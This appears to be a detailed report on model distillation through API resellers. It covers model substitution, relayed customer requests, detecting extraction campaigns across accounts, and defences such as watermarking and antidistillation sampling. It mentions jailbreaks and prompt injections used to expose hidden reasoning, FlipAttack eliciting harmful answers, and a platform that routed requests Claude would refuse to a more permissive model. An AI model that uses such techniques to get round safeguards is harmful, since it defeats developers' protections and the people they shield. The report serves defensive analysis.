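In 11 of the 24 combinations, LLMmap matched the answers to a model other than the one claimed. In three more, it matched them to the claimed model, but at an unusually large distance. With a false alarm rate of 3 percent, it would produce fewer than one mismatch on average if all 24 combinations delivered the claimed model, so chance is a poor explanation for 11 mismatches.

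| Model advertised | Closest match | Services | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E | Much weaker |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H | Weaker |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H | Weaker |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H | Same developer, without the extended reasoning |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A | Older version |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A | Stronger |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H | Stronger |
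| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, E | Newer |

Not all 11 failures are evidence of cheating. In four of them, the customer seems to have received a stronger or newer model than they ordered, and a reseller has no obvious reason to supply GPT-5 to somebody who ordered GPT-5-mini. Service A may have had a reason to supply a newer Gemini model, since it charged about seven times Google's price for the older version.

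The GPT-5 matches are also doubtful. GLM-4-9B is a small open-weight model, yet the "GPT-5" from services A and E scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real one on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, got only 3 percent of the same problems right when the team tested it, so GLM-4-9B probably didn't produce the services' answers. The services may have used a model missing from LLMmap's database, or switched between several. Model Equality Testing also found that both services' answers differed from GPT-5's, so the services had probably changed something, even if LLMmap misidentified the replacement.

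Across all the models and benchmarks, Model Equality Testing found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. Service E did best, with an average drop of 2.64 points on the mathematics and science tests, compared with 9.81 for Service A. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy, so customers couldn't have used price to find the better service.

A reseller may switch models to get around a safety control as well as to save money. Anthropic describes a platform that supplied Claude to life-science researchers in regions where Anthropic doesn't operate. Some of its customers disliked being blocked, and its developers added a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them.

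### The medical test

In the audit's most striking result, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent of MedQA questions correctly through Google's own API but averaged 36.95 percent through the three resellers. MedQA is based on the US medical licensing exam. The model also scored 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers on a legal test.

Qian cites the medical result as evidence of model swapping, but LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly on all three services. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money, though they couldn't confirm this. They also say a reseller can degrade the right model by shortening inputs, using bad settings or secretly changing the prompt.

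The three services failed in nearly the same way, each giving the same answer as Google's API on between 49.57 and 49.65 percent of the medical questions. Such similar results are unlikely to have arisen independently, so the three operators may have bought from the same supplier. A fault in shared software could also explain the similarity, since 11 of the 17 services ran on open-source relay programs, mostly one program and its successor.

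### Bad data for distillers and researchers

A laboratory that distils a model through a reseller can end up training on a different model's replies. Suppose it pays for 100,000 replies from Claude Opus and the reseller secretly answers 30,000 of the requests with a cheaper model. The laboratory can discard code that fails its tests, whichever model wrote it. It has no such check for written explanations or long chains of reasoning, which may be what it was paying for.

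The damage would also be greatest on the hard problems that a distiller values most. Qwen2.5-7B scored within 2 points of GPT-4o-mini on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but scored 3.33 percent on AIME, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44 percent. A laboratory that checked its supplier with GPQA could easily miss the swap.

Qian says that in the worst case a station may replace Claude with GLM or Qwen. If Alibaba bought from such a station, it could pay for Claude and receive answers from its own model, Qwen. Nobody has documented this, but the possibility of substitution is a reason not to treat a reseller's sales of "Claude" as a measure of extraction. Anthropic's own counts don't have this problem, because requests sent to Qwen never reach Anthropic.

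Researchers who use resellers risk publishing results under the wrong model's name. Of the 187 papers that used shadow APIs, 116 had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. Safety research is particularly at risk. When the team used a technique called FlipAttack to get harmful answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the official model scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers' versions scored about 0.67, so a researcher using a reseller would have concluded that Gemini was safer than it is.

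The team didn't repeat the 187 papers' experiments, so nobody knows how many of their findings would change. It withheld the titles and doesn't allege misconduct, since many of the researchers worked in places where the official services weren't available. It recommends that researchers report the exact service they used and keep checking the model during an experiment, because an operator can change it at any time.

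### Transcripts as a product

A station that always supplies the right model can still save every exchange. Transcripts from coding tools are especially useful for training. Qian points out that they contain real engineering problems, the surrounding code, long chains of reasoning and answers that a person has checked. A station's customers supply the tasks and pay for the replies, whereas a distiller working directly has to do both itself.

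Even a modest station, with 500 programmers each making 200 requests a day, could collect 100,000 exchanges a day this way, or 3 million a month. A buyer of these exchanges can't choose their subjects, though, and many would be routine or repetitive. The buyer also can't send test questions to find out which model wrote the replies, so it has to trust the reseller's label.

Stored transcripts may contain hidden data that their owners don't know about. According to the OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, a flaw affecting OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let researchers recover hidden reasoning, passwords and API keys from encrypted parts of public logs. Old transcripts could therefore become more valuable if someone found a way to read their hidden parts.

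Until September 2026, the public evidence that resellers sold transcripts was mostly hearsay from Chinese developers, which Qian called unverified. She also found datasets with no clear source that contained Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. They show that such material circulates, but a paying API customer could have made them as easily as a reseller.

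Anthropic's September report names SenseTime as a buyer of transcripts and says its vendors got them from applications or routing services that had logged people's use of Claude. Anthropic doesn't name the vendors or say how many transcripts SenseTime bought. It says more generally that proxy operators often save exchanges without their users' knowledge or consent.

The case against MiniMax is weaker. The shell company behind its proxy service hides its owner and sells only American models, and Anthropic infers from this that MiniMax set up the service to collect exchanges for training. But a reseller in China has little reason to sell Chinese models, which its customers can buy openly, and MiniMax might only have wanted the income. Anthropic doesn't report seeing any of the service's transcripts in MiniMax's training data.

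### Customers who received Claude without asking

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. This is also model substitution, but with a competitor's model in place of the seller's own. Because the companies had their own customers, they didn't need to buy transcripts.

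DeepSeek looked for signs that a customer was using a coding tool such as Claude Code, which can be set up to work with other companies' models, and relayed some of those customers' requests to Claude Opus. Moonshot relayed its requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

Xiaomi answered customers with its own MiMo models and later replayed the saved sessions through Claude to produce better training examples. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro to attract foreign programmers whose sessions it could use. The evidence is mainly that most of the replaying began just as the extended trial was ending. This is suggestive at best, because companies also offer free trials to win customers.

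| Company | What Anthropic says it observed | What it infers or doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Customers' requests arriving at Claude, and a system for extracting reasoning from saved exchanges | Whether Moonshot told its customers |
| DeepSeek | Software that selected coding-tool users and relayed their requests | That the customers probably didn't know |
| Xiaomi | Saved sessions replayed through more than 1,500 accounts | That the free trial was meant to collect them |
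| SenseTime | Purchased transcripts in its distillation pipeline | Amount and vendors not given |
| MiniMax | A proxy service run through a shell company | That its purpose was to harvest training data |

The customers' data went to Anthropic as well as to the company they had chosen. One Moonshot customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to find out whether one person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek relayed working credentials for a Russian government database. These customers presumably wouldn't have agreed to share such material with an American company, which supports Anthropic's view that they didn't know it was receiving their data.

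Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, says in NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* that the same conduct by an American developer would be "a large privacy scandal". Moonshot declined to comment.

The rerouting also complicates independent tests of Chinese models. Anyone who evaluated DeepSeek through a coding tool in July 2026 may have partly measured Claude. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations, if any, were affected. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek's official API as their baseline, but they finished testing in December 2025, well before the relaying Anthropic describes.

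### Real requests from real users

Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) contrasts the live customer conversations with "bulk queries". The difference matters for detection because Anthropic noticed some of the earlier campaigns when variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times. Relayed requests don't follow a shared template, since one customer wants to fix a payroll program and the next needs a database query, and each has a genuine reason to ask.

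Any text they share may also look normal. Claude Code attaches standard instructions to its requests, so Anthropic regularly receives those instructions from its own customers. If DeepSeek forwarded a Claude Code user's request unchanged, it would look much like a request from one of those customers.

The volume per account can also be low. Moonshot's 300,000 requests over ten days averaged fewer than six per day for each of its 5,380 accounts, which is less than an ordinary programmer sends in a morning.

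Filtering prompts can't solve this, because the operator decides what to do with a reply after Claude has written it. If two stations sent Anthropic the same question, and one deleted the answer while the other sold it, Anthropic would have to refuse both requests or allow both.

Some companies revealed themselves later by sending material they had saved back to Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek used new requests to recover the hidden reasoning behind earlier replies, and Xiaomi replayed whole sessions. Those requests are unusual enough for a filter to catch. SenseTime could train on the transcripts it bought without sending Claude any requests, and Anthropic may have learned of the transcripts only through SenseTime's own use of Claude. If a vendor sold the same transcript to three laboratories, Anthropic's logs would still show only the programmer's original request.

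## Detecting one campaign across many accounts and pathways

A laboratory that queries a model to extract its capabilities can spread the requests across thousands of accounts and several companies. To stop the campaign, someone has to work out which accounts belong together without banning the many customers who look similar. If the laboratory buys old transcripts instead, it sends the developer no new requests to detect.

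### Four tactics missing from the standard catalogue

Security teams use shared catalogues of attack techniques so that different companies can describe the same behaviour in the same terms. MITRE ATLAS is the catalogue for attacks on AI systems. According to SecureWorld, the September advisory fits most of the campaigns' behaviour into ATLAS but adds four tactics that the catalogue lacks:

- Evasion of regional and subscription rules hides where the users are and how many people or programs share each plan.
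- Central routing means that one system controls requests to many models and providers. Each provider sees only the requests it receives, which hides the size of the campaign.
- Automatic removal of metadata strips identifying details from requests before they reach the provider. Anthropic used such details to trace accounts to researchers at DeepSeek.
- Choice of pathway by cost sends each request wherever access is cheapest. The agencies' announcement, which Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* carries, mentions quotas as well as cost. Traffic at one company can therefore rise or fall because of a price or limit at another, which makes its volume a poor guide to the campaign's activity.

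Only the first of these necessarily breaks a developer's rules. Aggregators also route requests centrally, replace user details with codes, and look for low prices. A provider that finds these features behind a group of accounts still has to find out what the accounts are used for.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also say that the campaigns switch pathways automatically when a provider blocks one. Suppose OpenAI suspends 200 accounts and the same prompts begin arriving at Microsoft. OpenAI might think it has ended the campaign because the suspicious traffic on its own service has stopped. A sudden fall in traffic at one company and a matching rise at another would be good evidence of a single operator, but neither company can see both from its own logs.

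### Prompts, accounts and groups

A provider can look for extraction in individual prompts, in the behaviour of an account, or across a group of accounts.

Checking individual prompts works even when the customer's name and address are false. Anthropic, for example, has classifiers that look for attempts to draw out Claude's chain of thought. But prompt checks are little help against the data-analyst prompt that Anthropic published in February, because a filter that blocked it would also block a consultant preparing a sales report.

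Suppose 30,000 variations of the prompt arrive from 300 accounts, 100 from each. A company with an automated reporting tool could easily send 100 in a day, so looking at each account separately doesn't help much either.

Account checks work better against less careful distillers. The advisory's warning signs include frequent switching between models, thousands or even millions of queries on a single topic, and the round-the-clock use and immediate maximum usage described earlier. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), which proposes a defence against distillation, describes a single account as fairly easy to detect because it has to send requests so quickly. It describes hundreds of accounts that each behave like an ordinary user as a harder problem.

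The pattern is obvious once somebody puts all 30,000 prompts side by side. But the provider first has to pick those 300 accounts out of perhaps a million. It can look for four kinds of link, each of which also has innocent explanations:

| Link between accounts | What it may indicate | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | One operator or account supplier | Departments of one university share a card |
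| Network | Requests from the same server | Colleagues share an office connection |
| Timing | Software that spreads work over the accounts | A company runs one queue of jobs over several keys |
| Prompt structure | One set of extraction prompts | Customers use the same app or template |

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) says that companies mainly rely on request metadata, network addresses and signs of shared infrastructure. Metadata removal and proxies weaken these signals. Some recent research therefore examines how much a provider could learn from prompts alone or from request arrival times alone.

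### Finding a campaign in the prompts

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test batches of traffic, whichever accounts they come from. Their software converts each query into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to queries with similar meanings. It then compares a new batch of 1,500 queries with batches of past ordinary traffic. If s(A, B) is the average similarity between queries in batches A and B, the difference between a new batch N and an ordinary batch O is

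s(N, N) + s(O, O) − 2 × s(N, O).

The difference between two batches of traffic is close to zero if they cover the same subjects in the same proportions. The detector, which doesn't need examples of attacks, raises an alarm if the difference between a new batch and ordinary traffic is larger than 95 percent of the differences between ordinary batches.

The team tested 14 combinations of extraction queries and normal queries. The detector wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of the normal batches and caught every batch made up entirely of extraction queries. When extraction queries made up 10 percent of a batch, it caught 93.7 percent of the batches. When they made up 5 percent, it caught 59 percent of the batches.

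A commercial API would probably be harder to monitor. The extraction queries came from earlier research attacks, which used Wikipedia text, reading-comprehension questions and medical topics. The normal queries often came from a single narrow dataset, such as film reviews. Traffic to Claude covers far more subjects, so an unusual batch would stand out less.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tests the same method on real chatbot conversations, with much worse results. The method was set to a false alarm rate of 1 percent, but the actual rate was 11.6 percent. It caught a campaign of generated maths problems in 60 percent of weeks.

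Khilar's own monitor looks for groups of accounts whose topics differ from ordinary traffic in the same direction. Khilar developed it on about a million messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and treated each of 98,331 network addresses as an account. Khilar then inserted 50 colluding accounts into each week's traffic. Together they sent about 1,640 queries, or about 33 each, so none stood out by volume.

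The final test used 17 later weeks that had not been used to design the monitor. The monitor caught campaigns built from standard datasets in 86 to 100 percent of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2 percent. When the colluding accounts also sent ordinary prompts, the best version caught the campaigns in 50 to 96 percent of weeks. In the earlier development weeks, methods that examined accounts one at a time caught almost nothing.

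The main obstacle is that ordinary users also coordinate, often without meaning to. A homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problem. A monitor that looks for the most coordinated group each week can detect a campaign only when the campaign appears more coordinated than the students.

Khilar shows that detection has a firm limit when innocent groups ask exactly the same kinds of question as a campaign. If such a group appears in a fraction π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a fraction α of weeks, no test based on the queries can catch more than α / π of the campaigns. For example, if an innocent lookalike appears in one week out of five and the provider accepts false alarms in 1 percent of weeks, it can catch at most 5 percent of campaigns.

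In Khilar's simulation, customers benchmarking a model on a standard set of maths questions from three or ten accounts set off the alarm in about 80 percent of weeks, as often as distillation did. The alarm detects a coordinated change of topic but can't show what the answers were for.

The colluding accounts also made up a large share of all accounts in these tests, between 14 and 50 percent. At shares of 2.5 percent or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. A real campaign's share could be far smaller, such as 50 accounts among 100,000, or 0.05 percent.

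Campaigns that escaped detection were less useful to the distiller. Khilar trained a small student model on 3,000 exchanges from each type of campaign and tested it on school-level maths problems. The campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42 percent of the improvement from an easily detected one. This is weak evidence about a laboratory like Alibaba's, which starts with a much stronger model and wants coding and agentic skills.

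A laboratory that relays its own customers' requests may avoid most of this cost, because the requests are useful to it and look ordinary. Khilar concludes that a monitor that sees only the queries may never be able to detect such a relay. Anthropic detected Moonshot's relay, so it presumably had evidence beyond the queries.

### Extending a partial list

Finding some of a campaign's accounts can still help a provider find the rest. When one version of Khilar's monitor raised a correct alarm, 94 to 100 percent of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's accounts. If the provider already knew 30 percent of the campaign's accounts, perhaps from a shared card, comparing prompts recovered 96 to 100 percent of the full set. That last result is optimistic because Khilar gave the method the campaign's size and chose the threshold using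 the test data.

In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tries to extend a partial list without reading prompts. The method needs only the account key and the times when each request arrived and its answer finished.

Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before it sends its next request. Any one account is busy only about a fifth of the time, but the pool as a whole nearly always has eight requests in progress. Forty unrelated users might average eight as well, but the number would vary much more from moment to moment. Khilar measures this with the ratio

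R = variance of the pool's total / sum of the accounts' separate variances.

An account that handles one request at a time and is busy a fifth of the time has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the variances of 40 such accounts add up to 6.4. For unrelated users, the variance of the total is also about 6.4, so R is close to 1. If the shared pool's total stays close to eight, its variance and R are both close to zero.

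Other statistics detect other ways of sharing accounts, such as using them in a fixed order. Khilar tested the method on a small live service and on three hours of real traffic from Chutes, an AI model host. Given 20 percent of a pool's accounts, the method ranked all the others by how likely they were to belong to the pool. After 20 minutes, it ranked a randomly chosen account from the pool above a randomly chosen outsider 92 to 100 percent of the time.

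Even 92 percent is less useful on a large platform than it sounds, because on average 8 percent of the accounts outside the pool would still rank above an account in it. That would be about 240 accounts among the roughly 3,000 in the largest Chutes test, which a team of investigators could check, but 80,000 on a platform with a million accounts.

The method performed just as well on a pool that represented a legitimate company. In the Chutes traffic, it also found two real groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, that appeared to be relays, though the timing couldn't show whether anyone was using them for distillation. Searching the same traffic for one common type of pool failed when there were no known accounts to start from. Some pools leave no timing pattern, although avoiding one can slow the operator by around 40 percent when limits are tight.

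A provider could also run an experiment in which it delays the end of randomly chosen answers by a fraction of a second and watches the other accounts. If requests on account B come late only after delays on account A, the same program is probably using both. Because the delays are random, the provider can calculate exactly how likely such a match would be by chance. Genuine customers would wait slightly longer for some answers.

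Khilar, an independent researcher, wrote both papers alone, and both are preprints. Khilar recorded predictions before each experiment and published the ones that failed, 74 of 184 in the prompt study and 16 of 68 in the timing study. This is a good reason to trust the negative results in particular.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a developer has a million accounts, and 5,000 of them belong to extraction pools. Its detector catches 90 percent of the pool accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It flags 4,500 pool accounts and 9,950 innocent ones, so only 31 percent of the 14,450 flagged accounts belong to pools.

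If p is the share of accounts that belong to pools, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

Improving d can't help much here. Even if the detector caught all 5,000 pool accounts, only 33 percent of its flags would be right. Cutting f from 1 percent to 0.1 percent instead would leave 995 innocent accounts among the flags, and 82 percent of the flags would be right.

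Anthropic claims to do at least that well. Khilar quotes an October 2026 statement in which the company put its classifiers' false positive rate below 0.1 percent and said it had banned tens of thousands of distillation accounts, "often in less than two hours" after they started a campaign. A low false positive rate doesn't show how many accounts the classifiers miss, and a large campaign can still collect a lot of data in two hours. At 850 exchanges a day, the highest average in Anthropic's Alibaba case, an account makes about 70 exchanges in that time, so 25,000 such accounts could collect 1.75 million if each were banned after two hours.

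The academic error rates can't be used in this calculation because they aren't measured per account. Liu and colleagues' false alarm rate of 0.3 percent applies to batches of 1,500 queries. A developer that handled a billion queries a day would have about 667,000 batches to test each day, which would produce around 2,000 false alarms.

Links between accounts can do more than a somewhat better detector. Suppose 60 percent of pool accounts share a payment card or network address with several suspicious accounts, compared with 0.5 percent of innocent ones. If these links are unrelated to the detector's mistakes, the developer gets the following results:

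| Rule for flagging an account | Pool accounts | Innocent accounts | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| Link | 3,000 | 4,975 | 38% |
| Detector or link | 4,800 | 14,875 | 24% |
| Detector and link | 2,700 | About 50 | 98% |

Neither signal is convincing alone, but an account with both is almost certainly part of a pool. Requiring both means the developer misses 2,300 of the 5,000 pool accounts. It could ban the 2,700 it finds and use them to look for the rest.

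The 98 percent figure depends heavily on the two signals being unrelated among innocent customers. A company that benchmarks Claude from 20 accounts on one card would set off the detector and also have the link. If 5 percent of the wrongly flagged accounts had such a link instead of 0.5 percent, about 500 innocent accounts would remain and 84 percent of flags would be right. A developer should also consider what an account has been doing, as eSecurity Planet advises.

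The error rate matters for whatever the developer does next. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes altering the answers that distillers receive, but assumes the developer can already identify them. With the detector in this example, 69 percent of the customers who got altered answers would be innocent.

### Which signals survive on each pathway

The links a developer can use depend on how the requests reach it. The table shows what the developer can see on each pathway.

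| Pathway | Payment | Network | Timing | Repeated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native API | Visible, unless each account has its own card | Address of the last machine on the route | Visible | Visible while the developer keeps the text |
| Cloud provider that runs the model, such as Bedrock | Cloud provider only | Cloud provider only | Cloud provider only | Cloud provider only, often just during the exchange |
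| Cloud provider where the developer runs the model, such as Foundry | Cloud provider only | Mostly the cloud provider | Visible | Visible while the developer keeps the text |
| Aggregator | Aggregator only, unless customers bring their own keys | The aggregator's servers | Visible, but many users may share a key | Visible, but hard to separate by user without codes |
| Shared subscription | May link plans bought with one card | Addresses of the users' devices | Visible, but users' requests overlap | Visible, with several people's work mixed together |
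| Transfer station | May link accounts from one supplier | The station's servers or household connections | May link accounts in the same pool | Visible, but mixed with other customers' requests |

Repeated prompts can link accounts on more pathways than payment or network details can, but only while the provider keeps the text. Under zero data retention, the provider could still compare the timing of requests if it kept timestamps and account keys.

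Timing identifies a transfer station more reliably than it identifies the station's customers. Two laboratories that buy from the same station could look like one campaign, and a laboratory that buys from two stations could look like two campaigns, so the developer would have to combine signals. In the earlier example, a laboratory hid 200,000 prompts a day in the ordinary traffic of 20,000 accounts. If timing or payment showed that the accounts belonged together, the developer could find the similar prompts by searching all their traffic together.

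### What companies gain by pooling evidence

Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other companies, as the agencies recommend. An indicator might be the network address of a relay, a payment detail or text that keeps appearing in prompts.

A shared indicator helps mainly by narrowing the search. Suppose Anthropic gives Amazon a list of relay addresses, and Amazon finds that 1,000 of its accounts have connected from them. If half of these accounts belong to extraction pools, the detector from the earlier example would catch 450 of them and wrongly flag five others. About 99 percent of its flags would be right, compared with 31 percent when it checked a million accounts.

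In practice the result would probably be worse, because the other 500 accounts might carry the work of programmers who use the same transfer station. Their traffic would be harder to distinguish from a distiller's than the traffic of average customers would be.

Indicators also go out of date. Suppliers replace banned proxies so quickly that most addresses on a monthly list from Anthropic would belong to servers the operators had already left. By then, a hosting company may have rented the same addresses to someone else, whose innocent account would match the list.

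Sharing payment and account details poses a different problem, because even in hashed form they can show a competitor which customers the two companies have in common. If OpenAI sent Google the hashed email addresses of suspicious accounts, Google could find out which of its own customers also used OpenAI.

Sharing prompts reveals more. Companies could exchange hashed fragments of a suspicious template, like the shingles Google describes, and find near-copies without reading each other's logs. But anyone who already had a document could hash its fragments and learn whether another company's customer had sent the same text to a model. Even that could be damaging if the document were a confidential contract or a draft patent.

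Timing records are less revealing, but Khilar notes that the time an answer takes still gives away something about its content. To follow a pool from one service to another, companies would also have to exchange the times of individual requests, which is much more data than a list of addresses.

False positives largely determine how many innocent people these harms affect. If the developer in the earlier example shared the details of every account its detector flagged, it would expose 9,950 innocent customers to other companies. If it shared only the flagged accounts that also had a link, it would expose about 50. Its partners would then receive 2,700 pool accounts instead of 4,500, but that may be enough, because one correctly identified account can lead to others.

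Monitoring within a single company also reduces privacy. Khilar's prompt monitor needs a numerical summary of every query from every account to establish what ordinary traffic looks like, and it compares each week with at least the previous eight. A provider could delete the text and keep only the summaries and weekly scores, but customers who pay for zero data retention might reasonably object to that as well.

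SecureWorld points out that competing AI companies have no established mechanism for exchanging information on this scale, and that the advisory doesn't say who should set one up. Whoever runs one would need a way to correct mistakes. If Anthropic wrongly flagged a university's account and shared its card details with OpenAI and Google, the university could lose access to Claude, GPT and Gemini, and Google's support staff might not know why.

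## Verification, limits and altered answers

Before detecting a campaign, a developer can refuse customers based on their country or owner, ask for identification, cap spending, and keep its strongest model for selected organisations. It can also choose how much of the model's reasoning to show the customers it accepts. The US agencies want developers to go further and quietly change the answers that suspected distillers receive.

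### Country and ownership

Before September 2025, Anthropic's terms already excluded China, but Chinese companies kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled from places Anthropic doesn't serve, wherever they operate. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help intelligence services, even if their staff don't want to. It also warned that the companies could use Claude to advance their own models, including by distillation.

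Majority ownership is only one example of the control that Anthropic bans. Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60 percent of a Cayman Islands holding company, which owns 60 percent of a firm in Singapore. The Shenzhen company can run the Singapore firm because it has a majority at each step, so Anthropic's broader wording about control would cover this case. But a reviewer who only multiplied the stakes would get 36 percent and approve the firm, and Anthropic doesn't explain in the announcement how to count indirect stakes.

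TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major US AI company to publicly block customers because of foreign ownership, and reported that the ban could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. This broader claim is less reliable because OpenAI had begun blocking API traffic from China in 2024.

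If that estimate is right, Chinese-controlled companies were buying a lot of access to Claude, and some presumably bought it under their own names. Anthropic could link those customers' prompts to a real company. Any that moved to a transfer station after the ban became harder to identify, so Anthropic may have lost some information as well as revenue because of the rule.

The company that has to enforce a control depends on the pathway.

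| Pathway | Country, ownership and identity | Spending and rate limits | Changes to answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native API | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Claude on Bedrock or Google-managed Claude | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, or the developer through the model's training |
| Claude on Foundry | Microsoft has the account records, Anthropic is the seller | Azure quotas | Anthropic |
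| Aggregator | Aggregator, for its own customers | Aggregator for each customer, developer for each key | Whoever runs the model |
| Shared subscription | Developer, for the subscriber only | Developer, for the whole plan | Developer |
| Transfer station | Developer or cloud provider, for the pooled accounts only | Developer or cloud provider for each account, station for each buyer | Whoever runs the model, and the station |

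Some controls work only if the customer cooperates. OpenRouter has a setting that sends requests only to models whose developers permit distillation, but CNAS points out that customers have to turn it on.

### Identity and organisation checks

An ID check can show that a document is genuine, and a selfie can show that its owner took part, but neither shows who will use the account later. These checks are still useful against account pools if each person can pass only once.

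For example, when OpenAI let one ID verify a new organisation every 90 days, a person could verify about four a year, so creating a pool of 24,000 verified organisations in a year would have required about 6,000 people. OpenAI now allows only one account or organisation per person, so the same pool would require 24,000 people. The operator can still recruit or fake them, but needs four times as many.

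Checks also drive away genuine customers. Toner (2026) told senators that AI companies have to weigh preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. Suppose a developer with a million customers demands an ID from everyone, and 2 percent leave rather than send one. It loses 20,000 customers to hinder perhaps 5,000 pool accounts. Checking only the riskier applicants drives away fewer customers, which is presumably why Anthropic concentrated on educational, security research and start-up accounts in February.

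### Spending tiers and rate limits

Per-account limits barely restrain a campaign that uses many accounts, even if it collects long replies. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February cases totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. Across 24,000 accounts, that averages 6 to 17 million tokens each. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, the average account would have spent $125 to $333, which would fit within the current monthly cap on Anthropic's Start tier.

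A distiller may also need far fewer tokens. CNAS cites another estimate, from the research group Epoch AI, that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for all the supervised fine-tuning of R1. A pool of 24,000 accounts could collect that many at about 270,000 tokens each. A coding tool that sends 100,000 tokens with each request would exceed a limit of 270,000 tokens per account on its third request.

### Staged access

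A developer can also release a model in stages, giving its strongest abilities only to customers it has vetted. Anthropic says it offers Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations, and has extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

OpenAI has restricted access to some of a model's abilities rather than to the whole model. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and says the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

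Staged access makes an account pool much harder to build, because the operator can't get more accounts just by registering more customers. With 150 organisations, a developer can also ask any of them about a sudden rise in its traffic. The main danger is that an employee of a vetted organisation misuses its access or loses a credential. Anthropic's September report gives the approach some support, since only one of its misuse cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. But distillers had less reason to try to get those models, because most Claude models were easier to get.

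Restricting certain answers protects less than restricting access to the model. Anthropic says a distilled model can help with dangerous cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about it. If so, a laboratory could collect ordinary coding answers from the public version of a model like Astra and use them to improve its own model's ability to attack software. Refusals would stop a criminal who asked the hosted model directly, but not necessarily one who used the distilled model.

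### Hidden reasoning and watermarks

Hiding the chain of thought is the most common control on what customers receive, but it prevents users from checking how the model reached its answer. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) counts this among the harms of distillation, because fear of copying encourages developers to summarise reasoning and restrict what users can see.

The protection is also incomplete. CNAS says that prompt injections, instructions written to trick a model, can still make it reveal its reasoning. In a memo quoted in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, the White House similarly accuses distillers of using jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. Distillers can also ask the model to explain its work in the visible answer, as Alibaba did with every request. OpenAI found in a study of its own models that hiding the exact reasoning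 didn't always make a student model perform worse.

A watermark can help prove copying, though it doesn't prevent it. In a common design, the developer uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves and makes the model slightly more likely to choose words from one half. Ordinary text should contain about 500 of these favoured words in every 1,000. A 1,000-word passage that contains 560 is unlikely to have done so by chance. A student model trained on enough watermarked text may pick up the same bias, and the developer can then test that model's output for it.

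*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a way to hide a watermark in rewritten reasoning traces. If each Claude model had used a separate watermark key, the watermark might have shown which model influenced Kimi K3, but not how Moonshot got the text. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) treats watermarking as a separate task from making the text less useful for training.

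### Making answers harder to learn from

*Antidistillation Sampling* changes the reasoning while the model writes it. Before each token, the method estimates how much a stand-in student would suffer from training on each possible choice, and makes the harmful choices more likely. In simplified form, it chooses tokens in proportion to

p(token) × exp(λ × h(token)),

where p is the teacher's normal probability, h is the estimated harm to the student, and λ is the strength of the defence.

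Suppose the teacher would normally write "so" 60 percent of the time and "hence" 40 percent. If only "hence" harms the student, and λ × h is 0.5 for that word, the probability of "hence" rises to about 52 percent. One such change hardly matters to a reader, but a student is trained on a huge number of them. If the developer sets λ too high, the teacher starts choosing words that don't fit, and its own answers get worse.

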